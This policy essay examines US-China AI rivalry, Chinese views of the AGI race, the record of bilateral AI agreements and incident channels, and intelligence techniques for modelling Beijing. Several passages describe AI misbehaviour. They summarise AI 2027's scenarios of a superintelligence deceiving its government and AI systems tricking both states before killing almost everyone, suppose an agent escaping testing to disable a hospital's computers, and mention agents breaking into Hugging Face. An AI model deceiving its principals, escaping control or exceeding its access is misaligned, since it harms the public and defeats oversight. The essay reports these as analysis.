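In early September 2026, Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by People's Daily, responded to *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report that raised the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres. Its editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and accused Washington of slipping from a contest over rules into "fantasies of force".

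Global Times's main complaint is fair. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes describing attacks with missiles and bombs as "the final option" and the most dangerous, after sabotage and cyberattacks. But Global Times left out his advice to open diplomatic channels with Beijing and his doubt that AGI is China's main aim. Stokes also said that policymakers once learned about nuclear weapons and then worked "backwards from the science to the policy implications", which Global Times misread as an admission that he had sought policy impact from the start.

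Global Times also complained that most of the mainstream American press had ignored the report, and saw its silence as a way of indulging war fever. American editors may have thought that a think tank's hypothetical wasn't news. Heavy coverage would probably have looked like war fever too, in which case nothing the press did could have reassured the writer. American analysts make the same mistake when they interpret calm in Beijing as concealment.

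Global Times has a better case on the think tank's influence. Kurt Campbell, who co-founded CNAS, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, where Stokes has also worked. Ideas do get into American policy this way. But some of China's best-known foreign policy institutes are part of the state, such as CICIR, which is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. A Chinese official used to such institutes could easily mistake an independent American think tank's views for the government's, which would be mirror-imaging in the other direction.

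Godwin and Miller found that threatening commentary in authoritative newspapers often comes before China uses force. This Global Times editorial is weak evidence that China might do so, because the paper is much less authoritative than People's Daily and often publishes angry commentary. The editorial promised that China "will not let this fantasy succeed" but didn't say how.

### What Chinese writers think is behind it

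Chinese writers also respond to American slogans and policies, and they disagree about what lies behind them. It is unclear whether anyone senior in Beijing has read *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* or *AI 2027*, but an official could hear about a race without reading them. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out.

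Some Chinese commentators read American talk of a race as a cover for containment. In March 2025, Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative in the West?* compared American warnings about Chinese AI to CoCom, the Cold War organisation through which Western countries kept advanced technology from communist ones. An opinion piece in Huanqiu, the newspaper's Chinese-language sister, similarly argued that calls to widen the American lead serve American dominance. Yet its author was calm about AGI itself, expecting it to take major breakthroughs over the next five to ten years. A breakthrough in either country could give the other useful confirmation or a warning.

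Xi partly shares the containment view. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) interpreted his July remark about overstretching national security as veiled criticism of American chip controls. His opinion matters far more than a newspaper's, but he was objecting to a policy, and he could think the controls unfair and still believe that Americans are sincere about AGI.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), is less accusatory. In the June 2026 collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), she writes that the language of "winning the AI race" now dominates many policy discussions in Washington. She accepts that AI has major military implications and that no great power wants to fall behind. But she argues that if each country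 treats every advance as the other's loss, they will find it hardest to cooperate on safety when they most need to. Her centre has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with Brookings since 2019, so she knows American views at first hand, but she doesn't make policy.

The political economist Di Dongsheng compares the American pursuit of AGI to a quest for divine enlightenment. In *China's AI Strategy*, he prefers China's more practical approach of building specialised systems that earn money. But he thinks Americans sincerely fear that China will get to AGI first. If he is right, they might act on that fear. A Chinese official who agreed with him would therefore have more reason to worry about an American attack than one who thought the talk of a race was a sales pitch.

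In *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* (2026), Lu Chuanying, an academic at Tongji University in Shanghai, comes close to calling AGI a financial bubble. He complains that industry and engineers have defined AGI without an academic consensus. He thinks the usual timelines are too optimistic and that continued huge spending on chips without a breakthrough would be a serious long-term concern.

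In his essay for Xiao and colleagues' collection, Lu calls AGI an issue of "paramount strategic importance" and doubts that the state can limit itself to support and regulation when a technology is so uncertain and expensive. American calls for a national AGI project may have influenced him, but a Chinese academic could easily favour a larger role for the state without an American example.

Some in China see a real contest with the United States over AI. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, is the senior official who sounds most like an American hawk. According to Mint, he wrote in September 2026 that AI is the main battleground of the two countries' rivalry. His ministry is powerful, but it also benefits when leaders worry about foreign threats. Huang Ping, an academic at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, goes further. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game' China cannot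 afford to lose* (Zhou, 2026) reports his fear that China could decline as a power and even lose leverage over Taiwan. This is close to Aschenbrenner's view, but Huang's remedy is to reform Chinese research and free it from rigid bureaucratic targets.

### How alarm could confirm itself

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. One example of how this could happen is the November 2024 report of the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* describes the commission as well respected in Washington and recalls that the proposal drew wide attention among AI policy researchers. Martina and Tong (2024),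 in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported that the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

The feedback would have four steps:

1. *American alarm.* Americans warn that China might reach AGI first and call for a national project to beat it.
2. *Chinese inference.* Chinese officials conclude that Washington thinks AGI will be decisive and wants to use it against them.
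3. *Chinese policy.* Beijing starts a large AGI programme of its own, perhaps in secret.
4. *American confirmation.* American intelligence finds the programme, and the people who gave the first warning cite it as proof.

The second step depends on which interpretation Chinese officials accept. If they think the race is a cover for containment, they will probably invest in chips and more secure supplies. If they think American companies are talking up AGI to get subsidies and weaker regulation, they may do nothing. Only officials who think Americans are both sincere and right about AGI have a strong reason to copy them.

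A real American project would be more persuasive to Chinese leaders than a proposal. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China asking people what might make the leadership take AGI seriously. Most didn't know, but one suggestion was a high-profile American state project, especially one that openly aimed at dominance. President Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission is an Energy Department programme to use AI in scientific research. A Chinese official who focused on the comparison could easily mistake the mission for the project the commission wanted.

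### Where the American alarm came from

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, traces American fear of an AI race with China to 2017, when Beijing published its national AI plan. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had used the claim as a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

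A commission led by Eric Schmidt called in 2021 for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls the next year, a month before ChatGPT came out. According to Transformer, key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI only after that, and took up the idea that whoever reached it first would dominate permanently. Trump's advisers have been more divided about AGI. David Sacks, when he ran AI policy at the White House, defined winning the race as having the world run on American technology.

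Companies have cited the race with China to argue for very different policies. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on safety testing said it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan, including in support of looser copyright rules. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that America can win, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology. Both companies may believe what they say, but their talk of a race is poor evidence about what China is doing, since it is used to support both selling chips to China and withholding them.

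Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded RAND and another research centre that appears in the story, so it is not a neutral observer. Its account shows that companies gained from talk of a race, but their warnings could still be true.

In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that China isn't racing towards AGI. They say most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods are promising but probably inadequate. They also see no sign of a major Chinese investment resembling the Manhattan Project. In their view, the race is between American companies, which use the threat of a Chinese AGI to resist regulation. They wrote this in 2025, before China's Five-Year Plan mentioned AGI, but the plan's half-sentence about exploring paths to AGI doesn't weaken their argument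 much.

### Which links have evidence?

The table covers cases in which one country's action may have prompted a response in the other.

| Event | Possible response | Evidence for a connection |
|---|---|---|
| American missile shield, announced in 1983 | China's 863 Program, 1986 | Documentary: the scientists' letter to Deng |
| White House reports on AI, 2016 | China's AI plan, 2017 | Timing |
| AlphaGo's matches, 2016 and 2017 | China's AI plan, 2017 | Timing, and huge public interest |
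| China's AI plan, 2017 | American fear of a race | Documentary: Americans cite the plan |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | More encouragement for Chinese technology companies | Sheehan's account |
| American chip controls, from 2022 | More effort on cheap models and Chinese chips | Analysts' judgments and companies' complaints |
| American AI Action Plan, 2025 | A harder time for Chinese advocates of safeguards | One participant's remark |

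The dates are weak evidence that American reports shaped China's 2017 AI plan. The Obama White House published two reports on AI in October 2016, and China's cabinet issued its plan the following July, but the Go program AlphaGo fits that timing just as well. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute writes that more than 280 million people in China watched it play the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, early enough to have influenced the plan. Its win over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, two months before the plan was published, probably came too late. An account by one of the plan's drafters, or passages clearly borrowed from the American reports, would be far better evidence.

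Even if the White House reports influenced Beijing, they wouldn't be a good example of the feedback. They dealt mainly with research and regulation, and by Transformer's timeline, Americans only began to fear a race the next year. Chinese officials could have read the reports as advice on how to run an AI policy. If so, Beijing was following a useful example, and Washington then took the resulting policy as a challenge.

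Transformer reports that American technology and defence circles noticed the 2017 plan immediately, and SCSP was still citing it in 2025 as evidence of what Xi wants. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington how large an American lead would have to be for them to feel comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks many Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole industry. People who haven't decided how large a lead is enough can treat almost any Chinese plan as a reason for alarm.

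Export controls are a better test of Chinese policy because Beijing had to respond to them. Xi has pushed for an AI industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that the controls force Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and protecting themselves against future sanctions. The Huanqiu writer claims the controls only sped up China's development of its own technology. That may be partly true of chips, but DeepSeek blamed gaps in one of its models on a shortage of computing power.

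The controls do not seem to have started a Chinese rush to AGI, and they may have pushed China in another direction. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on spreading cheap open-weight models largely to its shortage of computing power, which the controls helped cause. But Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the AI Plus plan closely matches how Chinese leaders imagined the technology six years earlier, before the controls. The controls may therefore have reinforced a choice Beijing had already made.

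American officials could still see this response as confirmation that China is racing. If winning means that the world uses American technology, as Sacks believes, then cheap Chinese models in Africa and Latin America look like an attempt to win. Each side's reaction to the other would then have produced a contest over customers, which is less dangerous than a race to AGI.

### Would China want AI anyway?

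China has many domestic reasons to pursue AI, none of which depends on what a commission in Washington recommends. RAND reports that Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the government is trying to move away from growth based on cheap exports, and Transformer adds that China's population problems make this shift more urgent. The Party also uses AI for surveillance, and the state was already investing heavily in chips in the mid-2010s.

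This is a good reply to anyone who blames American rhetoric for China's AI ambitions. It is less effective against Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks China has mostly not joined the race Americans describe. His claim that the race is a fiction and his warning that it could become self-fulfilling are compatible only if the warning is about the future. A China that wants AI for its factories could still add a secret AGI programme if it became convinced that Washington was building AGI to use against it. It would already have many of the engineers and data centres it needed from its domestic AI work.

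The feedback might also affect Chinese safety policy before it affects spending. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards. This is only one person's remark, and Chinese advocates of safeguards have an interest in persuading Americans to tone down their language. Chinese regulators still strengthened their safety framework two months later, but the framework is voluntary. An official who wanted binding rules would have had to explain why China should accept them while Washington was promising to win.

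## Would Beijing accept agreements on AI risk?

Beijing has discussed AI risk and signed general statements about it. It has not publicly accepted any limit on how capable Chinese models may become, and it has not let foreigners check what Chinese laboratories are doing. Washington has not accepted such limits or checks for itself either, so outsiders have never seen how Beijing would respond to a serious reciprocal offer.

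### Deals in the scenarios

In most American scenarios, Beijing's answer depends on which country is ahead. In RAND's Cold War 2, the two countries are level and neither will stop, and in The Corked Bottle both cheat on their treaty. Aschenbrenner expected China to sign late, once it was clear that the United States would win. Washington would then offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and Beijing would accept because it had no better option. Anthropic similarly hopes that a large American lead would get China to cooperate.

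*AI 2027* gives the fullest account of a bargain. Its Chinese leaders explore a treaty while they are behind, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the American government slows down to make its AI safer and later reaches a deal with China. But each country's superintelligent AI does much of the bargaining, and the Chinese one secretly betrays the Party in return for resources in space. The Party eventually loses power. In the other ending, the two countries also make a peace deal, but it is a trick by AI systems that later kill almost everyone.

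Neither deal depends much on what Chinese leaders would accept, because by then they are relying on an AI that deceives them. A Party as concerned with its own security as Xi's might anticipate that danger and keep AI out of the negotiations.

### Which dangers suit a deal?

The five national security problems that Mitre described to the Senate are wonder weapons, broad shifts in national power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states. RAND has used them to examine where AGI gives the United States and China incentives for conflict or cooperation. Beijing's interest in an agreement would probably differ from one problem to the next.

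An agreement on wonder weapons would be the hardest to reach, because a country that expects to get one first has little reason to give it up, and its rival would struggle to verify that it had done so. Shifts in national power are almost as hard to negotiate over, because an agreement to prevent them would have to restrain growth and the spread of AI through the economy, which seem to be what Beijing mainly wants from the technology.

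The American and Chinese governments would both be worse off if a terrorist group could design a pathogen with a chatbot. But China would give up more to prevent this, because it would have to restrict the open-weight models that bring it users abroad.

Neither government wants an AI that escapes control. They could fairly easily agree to warn each other about one, but agreeing to slow down would be much harder because each would suspect the other of using safety as a pretext to catch up or stay ahead. Instability is the easiest problem to start on, since a telephone line between the governments doesn't reduce either country's capabilities. The 2026 agreements have mostly dealt with instability and loss of control.

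### The record

| Date | Agreement or proposal | China | United States | Limits and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | American declaration on military AI | Did not endorse | Sponsored | Voluntary principles |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | None |
| November 2023 | Woodside summit | Agreed to talks | Agreed to talks | None |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Co-sponsored | Led | Not binding; leaves out military AI |
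| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Attended | Attended | No joint statement |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity | Led | Co-sponsored | Not binding; leaves out military AI |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed | Human control over nuclear use; no checks |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Signed | Refused | None |
| July 2025 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed | Opposes central global governance of AI | None yet |
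| May 2026 | Beijing summit | Agreed to a dialogue | Agreed to a dialogue | None |
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | No published threshold for an alert |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military AI decisions | No public confirmation of a military limit | Announced by the Treasury secretary | No text, no checks |

At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, China joined the United States in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release. British ministers had said beforehand that some sessions might be only for like-minded countries, so China's absence isn't evidence that it refused.

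Two weeks later, President Biden and Xi met at Woodside in California and agreed that their governments would discuss AI risk. It took six months to arrange a meeting in Geneva, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

Beijing was slower to agree on nuclear weapons. Before the Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, but they made no such pledge there. A year later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is one sentence long, and neither country can check whether the other complies. Xi probably gave up little by agreeing, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to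 a machine. But it is the closest thing on record to a Chinese limit on AI before 2026, and getting it took persistent American diplomacy.

Beijing has been warier of broader statements on military AI. It stayed out of the American declaration, and in September 2024 it declined to endorse a "blueprint" that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul. Two months later, Xi accepted the Lima sentence. He may have preferred a narrow promise between two nuclear powers to a long list of principles that other countries, including some American allies, had drafted.

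After Trump returned to office, the United States began objecting to general statements on AI more often than China did. China signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries get access to AI. That September, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to centralize control of AI.

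A scenario in which China refuses to discuss AI risk conflicts with the record. But most of the texts China signed would not have required it to change anything, so they are weak evidence that it would keep a promise that required sacrifices.

### One dialogue, two names

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held the first session that September as part of the eighth round of their trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, chaired the session, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Xi then visited Washington, where the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

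The White House called its AI dialogue with China the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both countries had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese name, 中美人工智能对话 ("China-US AI Dialogue"), uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. The two versions are otherwise close. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article in the Chinese publication Caixin, includes a summary that describes the purpose as discussing the risks and benefits of AI, much as the American text does.

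Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including chatbots, so the White House's wording doesn't prove that Beijing now expects superintelligence, though an American reader could easily think it does. The Chinese foreign ministry's record of Trump and Xi's next meeting had Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but Xi talking about AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

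The choice of officials may reveal more than the name. China's foreign ministry usually runs AI diplomacy, but its commerce ministry said it would follow up on the new dialogue through the trade talks. On 8 October, when a reporter later asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and who would attend, its spokeswoman told him to ask the authorities responsible, the financial news site Wallstreetcn reported. Using the trade talks lets Chinese officials raise chips and tariffs with the same Americans who want to discuss runaway AI agents. They might demand a concession on chips in return for progress on AI. Neither government has published who proposed this arrangement.

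### What an alert would involve

Suppose an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing escapes and shuts down the computers of an American hospital. The company has to notice and tell its government. An official in Beijing has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and call someone in Washington with the authority to act. Washington then has to believe that it was an accident.

China and the United States would have to set up most of this from scratch. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for alerting each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Chan expects a higher threshold, involving serious physical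 or economic harm such as the loss of a hospital's computers. The channel could be busy every week with Triolo's trigger, but Chan's would miss many of the early signs that an AI developer was losing control.

In the hospital example, a prompt Chinese call could keep the Americans from retaliating for what looked like an attack. But the Americans would also learn that a Chinese company had an agent that could break into a hospital, and perhaps how it got in. Triolo doubts that the channel would last unless both governments could protect sensitive information. American officials would also know that Beijing could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

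Scenario writers shouldn't assume that the incident channel would work in a crisis just because both presidents agreed to it when relations were good. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Americans tend to regard a hotline as most valuable when relations are at their worst, whereas Beijing has sometimes refused to talk as a way to show displeasure.

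More recent military contacts are somewhat encouraging. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a two-day meeting in Washington in early November on crisis communications, and talks in Shanghai later that month on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed with one another.

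### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the wider summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to watch it". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump had also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies, which would be consistent with opposing global rules.

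The next day, Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that humans should always be involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that competition over AI would not affect this. If he was right, the understanding extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other major military actions.

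But the agreement didn't appear in any written statement released after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out. The Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't mention limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed in private and seen no need to publish it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark about human control as a promise about military systems. A Chinese statement confirming the agreement would settle the matter, and the presidents' next meeting is an obvious opportunity to issue one.

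Even a confirmed promise would leave unclear how closely officers must supervise AI. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether an officer could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. China's armed forces have an incentive to choose the single approval. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that they want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does, and he worries that commanders under pressure will come to depend on a machine's recommendations. Even if officers had to confirm each strike, one who approved 200 targets in a minute would have no time to assess them. The American armed forces would face the same temptation, and nobody has explained how either country could check on the other.

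### The missing November round

The White House had said the dialogue would meet again by November. On 10 November, Bessent set out what he wanted from it in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. This would let each government learn from the other without obliging any company to change its plans. In his Caixin article, Abiri suggested a more demanding subject for discussion, the requirements developers should have to meet before they release a system.

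United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. There seems to be no public confirmation that it took place, and no published result. This silence doesn't show that either side cancelled it, since China's commerce ministry disclosed the September session only afterwards, in a routine briefing on trade. But a scenario writer in early December 2026 can't treat the dialogue as an established institution with a working alert system.

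Relations over technology were getting worse. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent's department was therefore tightening controls on Chinese AI while he prepared to discuss AI safety with China.

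Beijing complained at the time and again on 1 December, when its commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI. The ministry also objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over the alleged theft of trade secrets, according to United Daily News. The same day, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". The presidents were due to meet in Miami later in December, for the fourth time that year.

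### Why does Beijing talk?

A real fear of AI accidents would explain well why Beijing agreed to the incident channel. The two governments agreed on it two months after American AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and by then Chinese regulators had begun to warn about models that escape from tests. But Beijing may mainly want early warning about American systems. In that case, it would be happy to receive alerts but slow to set up the domestic reporting it would need to send its own. If China made its companies report escaped agents and then passed a report to Washington, that would be much better evidence of concern than anything Xi said in Shenzhen.

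Other parts of the record are consistent with Beijing seeking relief from export controls. Chinese negotiators raised American restrictions in Geneva, and the AI dialogue is now part of the trade talks. But Beijing has been limiting imports of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, and Bessent said in November that there were few Chinese orders. Beijing could still want looser rules on remote computing, or an end to sanctions on its start-ups. However, it kept talking about safety after the new restrictions of 16 November. If relief were its only purpose, it might well have withheld cooperation that week, although it could have decided to wait for the Miami meeting.

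Beijing also cares about its standing among developing countries. It led the UN resolution on building AI capacity, and it proposed an organisation that would offer poorer countries technology as well as rules. Washington's refusal to sign in Paris made it easy for Beijing to look like the responsible power. Concern for its standing explains China's enthusiasm for large international bodies, but not for a closed dialogue with the United States, from which developing countries are absent. Beijing may value the bilateral talks for a different kind of prestige, since they imply that China is one of two AI powers.

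China's hostility to Amodei's call for a slowdown is evidence against some Americans' suspicion that China only wants to slow them down. A more plausible version is that Beijing wants to look cooperative while its companies catch up, and will keep talking as long as nobody asks for anything difficult. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation, and that September's modest results may be near the most the relationship can support. So far, though, Beijing has had little to stall on. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

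Beijing also has a reason to talk that has little to do with AI. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and both presidents want their meetings to look successful. A dialogue on AI is easy to announce. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) gives an example of the warm language that results.

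These motives can coexist. The Ministry of Commerce may care most about chips, the internet regulator about runaway agents and the foreign ministry about votes at the UN. Xi can satisfy all of them by approving more talks. The motives would conflict if Washington proposed a real limit, such as a halt in both countries to training runs above a certain size. Officials who feared AI would want to consider it, while those who wanted to catch up would probably advise Xi to refuse.

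### Limits and inspectors

China has accepted inspection of other technologies. Since 1997 it has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into its chemical plants. The rules are the same for every member, and China had little use for the weapons it gave up. But China has refused to join American and Russian nuclear arms reductions, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller, and in July 2024 it suspended arms-control consultations with Washington because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

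AI looks more like the nuclear case, because China is behind and cares about catching up. If the nuclear record is a guide, a large American lead would make Beijing less willing to accept limits. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner expect the opposite. They could still be right if the lead were so large that Beijing gave up hope of closing it, but Beijing would then be surrendering, and there is no example of that in the nuclear record.

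Beijing's answer would depend on the terms of the agreement as well as the size of the gap. Suppose the best American model scores 90 on some agreed scale of capability and the best Chinese one scores 75. A freeze would keep China behind, so Beijing would have good reason to reject it. A ceiling of 100 for both countries would let China catch up and then stop the Americans from pulling ahead again. Beijing might welcome that, and Washington would probably reject it for the same reason. *AI 2027* is therefore believable when it has Chinese leaders explore a treaty while they are behind, provided that the treaty is a ceiling and they trust the Americans to stay under it.

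Trust would require verification, which American export controls make harder. The most obvious way to verify a limit on training is to count the advanced chips in each country's data centres and check what they are being used for. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre might find smuggled Nvidia chips, which could lead to sanctions on the owner and the supplier. The inspector would also learn how far China's own chips had progressed, which would help Washington design the next round of controls. Even a Chinese leader who sincerely feared superintelligence could refuse inspections for those reasons alone. Washington could make inspections easier to accept by promising not to use the findings for export enforcement, but Congress would strongly oppose this, and Beijing would have to believe that later presidents would keep the promise.

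## How can a scenario model Beijing on its own terms?

Intelligence services teach several techniques against projection, and a scenario writer could use at least three: the key assumptions check, the analysis of competing hypotheses and "red hat" analysis. In 2004, after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, Congress told American agencies to use such techniques. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* teaches all three, partly to cope with "the inherent limitations of the human mind", but there is little evidence that they work.

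### The three techniques

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down their current judgment for everyone to see. They list every premise behind it, stated or unstated, and ask why each must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. Then they keep only the premises the judgment depends on and work out what information would overturn each one.

*Key Assumptions Check*, a set of notes on the method, gives the example of the 2002 Washington-area sniper. Investigators initially assumed that he was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. He turned out to be a Black man who had an accomplice and drove a blue Chevrolet. The example was chosen with hindsight, but a check at the time could at least have stopped investigators from treating it as settled that he was white and acting alone.

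The check also applies to the question a scenario is meant to answer. The Defense Intelligence Agency's companion manual, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), warns against questions with an assumption built in, such as "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" The question "What will Beijing do when it realises it is losing the race to AGI?" has the same fault, because it assumes that Beijing thinks it is in a race.

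Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is Richards Heuer's method for choosing between explanations. It has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how well they fit.
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.
5. Add up only the evidence against each hypothesis, and provisionally prefer the one with the least.
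6. Check whether the result would change if a few critical pieces of evidence were wrong or meant something else.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

In red hat analysis, which the CIA calls red team analysis, specialists reason from the adversary's position. The organiser recruits people who know the adversary's language, culture and working environment, and separates them from the analysts who usually cover the subject. The team asks first-person questions, such as "What worries me?" and "Whose advice do I trust?" It then writes the policy papers or orders that the foreign leader might produce.

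The results depend heavily on who is in the team. Americans who know little about China would only mirror-image more elaborately, and Kent's mock Kremlin shows that people with inside knowledge can also get it wrong. But the technique doesn't need a large budget. Britain's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) is mainly for individuals and ordinary teams who want to use such methods in their daily work.

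### Do they work?

Most of the experiments are on ACH. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. A randomly chosen half learned and used ACH, while the rest could work as they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as the languages he spoke. The analysts also knew how common each fact was in each tribe and how large the tribes were, so there was a correct answer.

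Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH (36 percent) chose the right tribe, compared with eight of the 24 in the other group (33 percent). Guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. The ACH group paid more attention to which facts distinguished the tribes, and 15 of them checked how sensitive their conclusions were, compared with one in the other group. But only three analysts in the ACH group used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 in the other group, and ACH has no step for considering how likely a hypothesis was to begin with.

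Most of the ACH group didn't follow the method, either. Only five relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as the fifth step requires, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The experiment therefore tests the effect of teaching analysts ACH better than it tests ACH applied perfectly, though an agency can only teach the method.

The same 50 analysts also gave each tribe a percentage. Each analyst's four percentages should have added up to 100, but the totals averaged 177 in the ACH group and 154 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Rescaling each analyst's percentages to add up to 100 and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61 percent. That is a larger improvement than ACH produced, although some of it is automatic because averaging makes even random guesses less extreme.

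Earlier studies were smaller. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 participants, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with some. Two others had 27 participants each, one using students and the other junior engineers. The student study had no comparison group, since all the students used ACH. Later, in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2023), Karvetski and Mandel gave participants reports of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and again found no advantage for ACH.

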